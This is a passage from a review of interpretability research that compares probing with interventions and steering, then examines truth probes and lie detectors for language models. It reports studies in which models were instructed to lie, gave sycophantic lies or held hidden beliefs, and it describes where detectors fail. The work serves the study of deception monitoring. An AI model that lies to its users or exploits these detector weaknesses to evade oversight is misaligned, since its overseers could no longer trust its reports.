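The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, where the activations have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the words were visible in its input.

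| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
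| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probing and intervention results differ most clearly for phrase boundaries. A probe detected them far more often than chance, yet removing them did not worsen BERT's word predictions. INLP, the removal method, can leave a property behind in nonlinear form, but that matters less here because only the matrix that turns activations into word scores came after the last layer, and that matrix is poorly suited to using nonlinear information.

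Elazar and colleagues concluded more generally that probe accuracy does not track a property's importance to the model. The rank correlation between the two was only about 0.09 in magnitude (p = 0.87). But this result rests on six properties, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be statistically significant. It also depends on how one scores the probes. If one first subtracts the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, the same table gives a correlation of 0.77 between probe performance and lost word accuracy. Named entities account for much of the change, because their probe accuracy of 93.5% is the highest of the six but only seven points better than guessing. The experiment establishes that a decodable property can be irrelevant to a later computation, but not that probe performance is generally uninformative about importance.

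The result for grammatical roles is also weaker than it looks. Removing them meant deleting 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was almost as damaging. When the team hid each word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal. By the team's own rule, this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles.

When the words were hidden, removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy much more for some words than for others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Whether a model uses a property can thus depend on which predictions one examines.

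The team also applied the method layer by layer, which tested the pipeline hypothesis. When words were visible, removing part of speech did the most damage in layer 11 of 12, causing a drop of about 41 points, though the hypothesis places this property early. Named entities fitted the hypothesis better, since they mattered most in the last layers. When words were hidden, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again in layer 12. The original claim was about a larger version of BERT, so these results don't refute it. But the order in which properties became decodable did not reliably match the order in which BERT relied on them.

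### Information that outlasts its use, and information that precedes it

Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers had a small effect. A plausible explanation is that the model uses them there and they remain decodable afterwards.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar pattern in a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and computes a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. It makes its final prediction from an additional summary token. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, and it eventually reached 100% accuracy.

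They then trained linear probes to predict the total count from single tokens, and patched the same kinds of token between images. In one example, the first image contained objects A and B, and the second contained only A. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A was in both images. So A's token must have contained something about the rest of the image. Yet probes on object tokens in these layers predicted the count poorly. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but patching object tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the summary token were over 90% accurate from the middle layers on, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

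A researcher who picked the layer with the best probe on object tokens would have picked one where those tokens no longer mattered.

More caution is needed about the tokens that influenced the answer when patched but gave poor probe results. Those probes may have done badly for lack of data, since each had to learn ten categories from one 768-dimensional token per image, using 750 of the dataset's 1,000 images for training. They were also trained to predict the exact total, whereas patching sometimes transferred only part of it. Copying an object's token from an image with three objects into one with a single object could raise the answer to 2, but never to 3. The middle-layer tokens may therefore contain partial information about the count that a probe trained on different labels would detect. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still writing to the summary token, in which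 case later layers could overwrite a patch there. The team checked the patterns on 20 pairs of images, all with the same trained network.

A probe can also mix information the model uses with information the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a probe for truth, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In the sum h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is. If w is the probe's weight vector, the probe's score is w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ), and the size of w·dᵢ measures how much weight the probe gives to feature i.

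The team instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would have given two or three.

They then ablated different groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

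- Features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers when the team removed 16 of them and 27% when it removed 54.
- Features that ranked highly only in the probe flipped 6%.
- Random features flipped 1%.

This result comes from one model in one small preprint, and the 27% is a favourable figure. Across five resamples of the data, the averages were 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only ones. When the team chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The shared features also had an advantage because the team had selected them partly for their influence on the answer.

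Another result from the same experiment is more favourable to the probe. The team selected 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, which depends on both their weights and how active they are. Ablating these flipped 17.6% of answers, more than ablating the 16 shared features did, although the selection used no information about the model's output. Combined with the activations, the probe's weights were a fairly good guide to what the model used, though they were a poor guide alone.

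*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) gave language models yes/no questions about fictional worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model tested, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the premises with at least 96.9% accuracy, while the models answered correctly between 35% and 53% of the time.

Two interventions on a direction associated with the answer in Qwen2.5-7B had very different effects. The first tested pairs of prompts in which cause and effect had swapped places. Deleting the direction shrank the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts by 96%, whereas deleting a random direction had almost no effect. But pushing the activations along the direction changed the accuracy of the model's answers by at most 2.5 points. Published alone, the deletion experiment would have been interventional evidence that the model uses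 the direction, and the pushing experiment would have been a null result.

The deletion is the weaker of the two tests. Ding and Zhang built the direction from the differences in activations between such pairs, so deleting it was likely to make the pairs more alike whether or not the model relied on that direction to answer. The comparison with a random direction does not solve this problem.

### Why the best detector need not be the best lever

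Researchers often steer with a direction that they found by training a probe. Some simple algebra shows why this may not work well.

Let Δμ be the mean difference for some concept. A probe w gives each activation the score w·h. It detects the concept well if the average scores with and without the concept are far apart, compared with how much the scores vary within each group. If Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups, the variance of the scores within a group is wᵀΣw, so the best linear detector maximises

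J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives (wᵀΣw)Δμ = (w·Δμ)Σw. Σw must therefore be proportional to Δμ, so w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, which is Fisher's discriminant direction. It matches the mean difference if the activations vary equally in all directions, but not in general.

Suppose a model has two activations, and a concept raises the first by 2 but does not change the second, so Δμ = (2, 0). The activations also rise and fall together for an unrelated reason, such as sentence length. Each has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The discriminant is then proportional to (5, −4). The second activation carries no information about the concept by itself, but subtracting it cancels much of the shared noise. This raises J from 0.8 for the mean difference to 2.2 for the discriminant.

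When the discriminant is used for steering, however, part of the push goes into lowering the second activation. That part is wasted if later layers depend only on the first activation, which rises by 0.78 for a push of length 1 along the discriminant and by 1 for the same push along the mean difference. But if later layers compute 5h₁ − 4h₂, the discriminant is better, because it moves that quantity by 6.4 instead of 5. The algebra therefore shows that the best direction for detection can differ from the best direction for steering, and that which direction steers better depends on the rest of the model.

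Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared directions along a path between the two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

As λ increases, the direction moves from near the discriminant to almost exactly the mean difference. In the example above, λ = 5 gives a direction proportional to (5, −2), and λ = 95 gives one proportional to (25, −1).

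They measured detection as the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. They measured steering by how far it moved the model's preferences towards true answers or positive words. Since stronger steering usually has a larger effect, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

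For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, detection was best, at 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was close to the average variance within the groups. It fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ at least ten times larger than the best value for detection. The test was repeated at ten depths, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions, or tied with them. The combinations cover only two concepts and three models, so they are not 60 independent experiments, but the pattern is very consistent.

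How well probe directions steered the model, compared with the mean difference, varied by concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe did about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. Using matching texts for probing and steering eliminated the intermediate direction's advantage in two models and reduced it in the third. For a third concept, whether the model could answer a question, the probe direction steered almost as well as the mean difference in two of the three models.

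AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, gave similar results. As Sadeghi and Becker summarise it, trained probes and mean differences detected concepts equally well but differed as interventions, and the mean difference was a strong baseline. Sadeghi and Becker added to this work by examining options between the two and holding side effects constant.

A weak effect from steering along a probe's direction is poor evidence that a model doesn't use the concept. The model may use it, but the probe's direction may be better suited to detecting the concept than to steering with it.

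### What decides whether a push works

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, broke the effect of steering into three factors. Suppose a push v changes the model's score for each word in its vocabulary. To a first approximation these changes are Jv, where J contains the sensitivity of each score to each activation. A word's probability pᵢ then changes by pᵢ times the difference between its own score change and the average score change, weighted by probability. Now let r be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the concept's words gives a covariance, which splits into a product:

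change in the concept's probability ≈ Cov(r, Jv) = σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

Here σ is a standard deviation over words, weighted by their probability. The first factor, *capacity*, is how much the push changes the output. In the toy network, h2 has no capacity, and h3 contains no information but has twice the capacity of h1.

The second factor is *responsiveness*, which equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the combined probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.1 when q is 1%, so steering towards a concept is hard when the text makes its words very unlikely. The third factor is *alignment*, which measures whether the words that gain probability are the ones that express the concept.

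Shafran and Geva tested this with 50 concepts in models from four families. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely. Capacity was concentrated in few directions, typically an effective number of 23 to 47 in activation spaces of several thousand dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than trained probes, which had 38% more than random directions.

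This explains part of the gap between detection and steering. To narrow it, the team trained probes restricted to the 128 directions with the most capacity for each concept. Median detection accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%, while median steering performance improved by between 17% (in Llama) and 118% (in Gemma). The steering score, adapted from AxBench, rewards both expressing the concept and staying fluent. Ordinary probes had apparently relied on directions that have little effect on later layers, even though more influential directions contained nearly as much information.

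Steering results also depended heavily on the text. The best direction for a concept in one context, when applied in another, kept at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction for the new context. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had little in common. A single failed steering experiment may therefore reflect the choice of prompts more than a flaw in the sketch, and a single success may not extend to other prompts.

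### Forecasting steering without changing the model

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found a measurement that could often predict, without changing any activations, whether an intervention would work.

A language model ends with a matrix that converts its final activations into a score for every word. Activations have the same number of dimensions in every layer, so researchers can also apply this matrix to an earlier layer and see which word scores highest, a method called the logit lens. Billa's score for a layer is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring word is already the correct next word.

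The main test used 24 concept families with similar templates, two classes of answer and about 22 items in each class. For each family, Billa compared the highest score at any layer with the largest change in a target word's probability under mean-difference steering. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The score also helped choose a layer. For four of five broader families in Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest score was at least 99.7% as effective as steering at the best layer.

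The forecast was much worse when the families differed in format and number of answers. The correlation was then 0.18, which is not statistically significant. Billa plausibly attributes this to those differences. If so, the high correlations come from unusually uniform conditions. They also depend partly on concepts with scores near zero, which nearly always fail to steer. Among families with scores above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three others.

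The score also failed to predict some individual results. Grammatical gender in English had a fairly high score of 0.50, but steering raised the target word's probability by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 40%, which left little room for an increase. Shafran and Geva's formula makes this doubtful, because it implies that a concept at 40% is close to its most responsive to steering.

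Ordinary probe accuracy would not have given these forecasts. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. A trained probe can use any direction that separates the examples, whereas Billa's score tests the one projection that the model applies to produce words. This matters for steering because adding a direction d to the activations changes the word scores by roughly the output matrix times d. If that change favours the target word, steering should make the word more likely.

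The score is observational because computing it leaves the model's activations unchanged, but it draws on knowledge of how the model works because it uses the output matrix, the last step of the model's own computation. It is an exception to the idea that researchers learn little about control by reading from a model, but the exception is too narrow to justify probes in general.

The score also predicts only whether steering will work, while most sketches claim more than that. Steering along a late-layer direction that directly makes "France" a more likely output could work very well, even if the model works out elsewhere which country Paris is in. Billa tested the score systematically only on single-word answers. For the five broader families in Gemma-2-2B, it was zero throughout the first 16 layers, whereas Sadeghi and Becker successfully steered truthfulness and sentiment a little before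 the middle of their models. A low score in the middle layers is therefore no reason to reject a sketch about a behaviour that unfolds over many words.

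## Truth: claims that began with probes

A language model's output is an unreliable guide to what is true. A model trained to imitate people can repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters can learn to make errors the raters don't notice. If a model's activations distinguished true statements from false ones regardless of what the model wrote, a probe could serve as a lie detector. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams claimed to have found such a signal, some using only probes and others also using interventions.

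### A probe trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels. Such a probe could in principle work on questions that no human can answer. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻).
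2. Run the model on both texts and store the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the clearest difference between the two groups would be the final word.
4. Train a linear probe, whose output p lies between 0 and 1, to minimise this loss, averaged over the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

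The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever labelling made it more accurate.

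On ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the models' own answers were. Probes trained on Amazon reviews did as well on other tasks as probes trained on those tasks.

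One test came closer to lie detection. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

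Burns and colleagues claimed that activations contain information about which answer is correct. They also claimed that logical consistency picks out the model's knowledge, because few other features would satisfy it. Their evidence for both claims was that correct answers could be decoded from activations, and they acknowledged that in practice CCS just finds a direction with high accuracy.

### Planted distractors

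A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out knowledge. For any yes/no property of the questions, such as having an even number of words, let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0, so a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by detecting only whether the number of words is even.

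A second theorem extends this to probes with an imperfect loss. After correcting a small asymmetry in the formula, Farquhar and colleagues showed that replacing p with 1 − p in both halves of any chosen pairs leaves the loss unchanged. Any other classification of the questions can therefore have the same loss as the one that training found.

The theorems don't show whether a linear probe could express these classifications, or whether training would find them. To test this, the team added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS classified the reviews well without the added words, but its accuracy fell to 50% with them. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two simpler methods, one that looks for the main axis of variation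 and one that looks for clusters, also found the added word.

Both halves of a pair contain the same added word, so a CCS probe can't succeed by detecting the word alone. It has to respond one way to "Banana" after "positive" and the opposite way after "negative". The activations evidently contain even this arbitrary combination, prominently enough that CCS finds it instead of the review's sentiment.

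In a more realistic test, the distractor was the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt said she thought a review was positive or negative, again at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes might only detect whether her word matches the label, so this may not show that the model represents her beliefs. In another experiment, the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies, while the simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

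CCS was also sensitive to ordinary changes in wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its accuracy changed when the prompt asked for a literal interpretation.

Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the claim that the information is present held. But the experiments overturned the claim that consistency identifies a model's knowledge. The original paper contained a hint of this, because taking the main axis of variation in the differences between paired activations gave 70.1% accuracy, almost as much as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the answer word, but that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

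### Probes that failed on "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network with three hidden layers on the activations of two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, as the models read statements labeled true or false. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which re-examined the method, explains that each classifier was trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. Accuracy on the new topic was high.

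Despite their paper's title, Azaria and Mitchell mainly made a claim of presence, that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is true. Their evidence was again that a probe could decode this information. Some researchers went further and took disagreements between probes and outputs as signs that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, identified other ways such disagreements arise. For example, a probe is often better calibrated than the model's outputs when the model is uncertain.

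Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a more basic problem with Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which was trained only on affirmative statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". When they inserted "not", which reverses whether a statement is true, the classifier failed to generalise. They concluded that it had learned something correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. They did not take this as evidence that models lack beliefs. Their post *still no lie detector for llms*, which reports tests on LLaMA 30b, also rejects recent arguments that language models cannot have beliefs.

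Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activation at the end of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

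The formula implies that true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), while true and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements therefore uses the direction t_G + t_P. Its ability to separate negated statements depends on

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe correctly separates true from false negated statements only if t_G is longer than t_P. If they are equally long, it can't separate the statements at all, and if t_P is longer, it reverses the two.

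Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from affirmative and negated statements together. Along t_G, true and false statements separated with an AUROC of 0.98. (Sadeghi and Becker used the same score, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly reversed.) The direction also worked on topics held out of training, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and in German. A classifier based on the two directions was 94% accurate, both on factual statements and on lies the model itself had produced. The same structure appeared in several model families.

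The claim that truth sits in a two-dimensional subspace still rested on decodability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) narrowed it in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, where they measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained in the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities got almost all the negated ones wrong, as the algebra predicts when t_P is longer. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed in a similar model, the two directions explained about 33% each. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probes transferred to negated statements. The two-dimensional subspace therefore seems to be a stage in the computation, at least in this model.

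The negation failure also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from weaker models rather than the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard. They also used one layer per model, so the stronger models may just have been further along in their computation at the chosen layer.

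Azaria and Mitchell's claim counts as "narrowed". Truth was decodable from the activations, but their classifier did not detect truth in general.

### Claims that had interventions from the start

Marks and Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth* in October 2023, after the negation failure had become known. According to Bürger and colleagues, patching experiments led Marks and Tegmark to conclude that models encode a statement's truth at its final token. A probe they trained there on affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and new types of statement, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements did not.

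Marks and Tegmark then intervened along the directions that different probes had found. Directions that classified statements about equally well had different effects on the model's judgements of true and false, and the mean-difference direction had a larger effect than the direction from a trained classifier. Bao and colleagues describe the mean-difference directions as highly causal. Marks and Tegmark's claims therefore covered the model's use of information about truth as well as the presence of that information, and their results agree with the later finding that the best direction for detecting truth is rarely the best for steering.

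Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023 to make language models' answers more truthful. They used probes to find attention heads whose activations predicted truthfulness, then pushed those activations in the truthful direction as the model generated its answer. This made answers to TruthfulQA more truthful, but strong pushes also made them less helpful.

A model can avoid false answers by saying "I have no comment", so researchers often use a combined score for answers that are both true and informative. A more recent steering method, in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), raised this score in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with little change in general ability. The test was small because it used only 81 TruthfulQA questions, some of which went into building the directions. The result supports the claim that steering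 activations can make answers more truthful, but it doesn't establish that the directions represent truth, since steering a model towards caution or literalness could have the same effect.

### Transfer across tasks, layers and instructions

By 2025, the claim that probes can decode truth from activations had good support. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on statements about animals. These probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. The truth probes thus passed a version of the random-network test that BERT's sentiment probes had failed, although Bao and colleagues report this result for only one dataset.

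Their probes, trained only on simple statements, also transferred to questions and answers. To test whether this was useful, the team had the model answer trivia questions repeatedly and kept only answers that a probe classified as true. Accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. These figures imply that the probe discarded about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones, so it was useful for filtering answers but weak at detecting lies.

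Transfer was much worse when the model had a reason to say something false. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions in two models labelling statements "True" or "False". Under deceptive instructions, probes tracked the answer the model had been told to give rather than whether the statement was true, so they added little to what the output already showed.

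In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote or adapted statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one of these kinds generalised well to the others. But the probes did hardly better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own earlier answer to agree with a user.

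The probes also did poorly when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies in this setting because those statements violated the user's expectations. Under this labelling, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither pattern.

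Sycophancy was less distinct from factual kinds of truth before the models were trained as chat assistants. Probes for those factual kinds detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Further training of a model may thus make a truth probe less reliable.

Poulis and colleagues tested probes only on facts and arithmetic but varied the difficulty. The probes transferred well between simple tasks but poorly to tasks that require intermediate steps. The table shows their results alongside those of Ying and colleagues.

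| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
| The same, with the model asked to check correctness | Simple facts about cities | 1.0 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | below 0.65 |
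| Any of five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 |
| Statements by a model told to pretend dishonesty | Five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, also changed the directions. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. But this comparison used ordinary cosine similarity, which Ying and colleagues found accounted for only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version that gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most accounted for 98%. A more convincing result is that probes trained without the question lost accuracy when Poulis and colleagues added it, sharply in some layers. They studied only models with up to nine billion parameters.

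Other recent tests had similar results. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) changed the form of statements and found that the separation between true and false ones depended on a superficial resemblance to familiar text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Bürger, who had proposed the two-dimensional subspace, is one of the study's authors.

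Greater capability doesn't solve the problem either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters. All the detectors improved with model capability when prompts induced the models to lie, but the probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney had verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. A detector that read this reasoning still had 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the verification favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

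### One direction, or several added together

A probe can fail on new statements because it learned to detect something other than truth, or because no single direction separates true from false in both the old and the new statements. Training a probe on both kinds together helps distinguish these explanations, because success shows that such a direction exists.

By this test, the early failures came from probes that tracked something other than truth. Probes trained with labels still found the sentiment of reviews when CCS found the word "Banana" instead, and the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues identified also worked for negated statements. The persona results probably have the same explanation. Von Klinski and colleagues recommend training probes on data in which truth is not correlated with confounding concepts, which would help only if truth can be separated from those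 concepts.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their kinds of truth and lying, and it did well on every one, so sycophantic lying also passes the test. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that earlier probes had failed to find it. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked for one kind of truth and were near chance on the rest. Both findings support their view that general and specific directions coexist on a "spectrum". The stronger claim that truth has only one direction is therefore wrong for these models.

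It is less clear that the model itself has a general notion of truth. Suppose factual truth moves the activations along d₁, and honesty towards a user moves them along an unrelated direction d₂. A probe along d₁ + d₂ would classify both. Probes can't rule this out, but an intervention might, since later layers should respond to a general direction if the model uses one.

Ying and colleagues ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B. For 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones that is useful for monitoring but not for steering.

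This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A change of 0.05 alters the ratio between the two probabilities by only about 5%. The questions tested factual knowledge, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. All the directions came from trained classifiers, which steer truthfulness less well than mean differences do. It is undecided whether models use a general truth direction.

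The counting and arithmetic results are harder to classify. Poulis and colleagues could decode truth from the five-city counting task when they trained on it, so missing information doesn't explain the poor transfer to that task. However, they trained each probe on a single task, so the results don't show whether one direction could cover all the tasks. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on that task had an AUROC of only 0.59 when they asked the model whether the sum was correct. The model may not have computed the answer, or it may store the answer in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

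### Did the early interventions help?

The claims with early interventions have lasted somewhat better, but mainly as claims about what the model uses, which Burns and colleagues and Azaria and Mitchell had not tested. No later study described here overturns Marks and Tegmark's finding that pushing along truth directions changes a model's judgements, and the small gains from Ying and colleagues' specific directions are consistent with it. Li and colleagues' claim that such pushes can make answers more truthful has also held as a claim about control.

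Marks and Tegmark's interventions did not similarly protect claims about a single, general direction. As later tests moved from simple facts to sycophancy, counting and new instructions, their results narrowed in much the same way as those of Bürger and colleagues. The claim that truth is decodable from activations held with or without interventions.

Even the advantage at the level of use is hard to attribute to interventions alone. Marks and Tegmark knew about the negation failure and included negated statements in their training data, which probably did more than the interventions to help their directions generalize.

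The two-direction formula shows why an intervention might have missed the negation problem. A false affirmative statement has the activation μ − t_G − t_P. Adding 2(t_G + t_P), which is the flawed probe's own direction, gives μ + t_G + t_P, the activation of a true affirmative statement, so the intervention would have succeeded. Adding the same vector to a false negated statement gives μ + t_G + 3t_P. If later layers respond only to t_G, this would also work, even though the probe fails on negated statements. Testing the probe on sentences with "not" revealed the flaw without any intervention.

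An intervention would probably have been a more useful test of CCS. Pushing activations along a "Banana" direction should have little effect on whether a model calls a film review positive, so a null result would have been a warning. The Alice case is harder because the prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies. A model might well use her opinion in its own answer, in which case steering along that direction would have worked even though the feature was not the model's knowledge.

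## World models: probes followed by edits to the model's internal state

Truth is hard to study partly because nobody knows for certain what a language model should store when it reads a statement. Board games avoid this problem because the moves so far determine where every piece stands. Researchers have therefore used games to study whether a model trained only to predict sequences builds a *world model*, an internal representation of whatever produced the sequences, or relies on statistical regularities in the sequences.

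The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) presented in *Emergent World Representations*. That first paper included both probes and an intervention, and later teams have tested its claims at all four levels.

### A board that the model never saw

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change squares on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some work.

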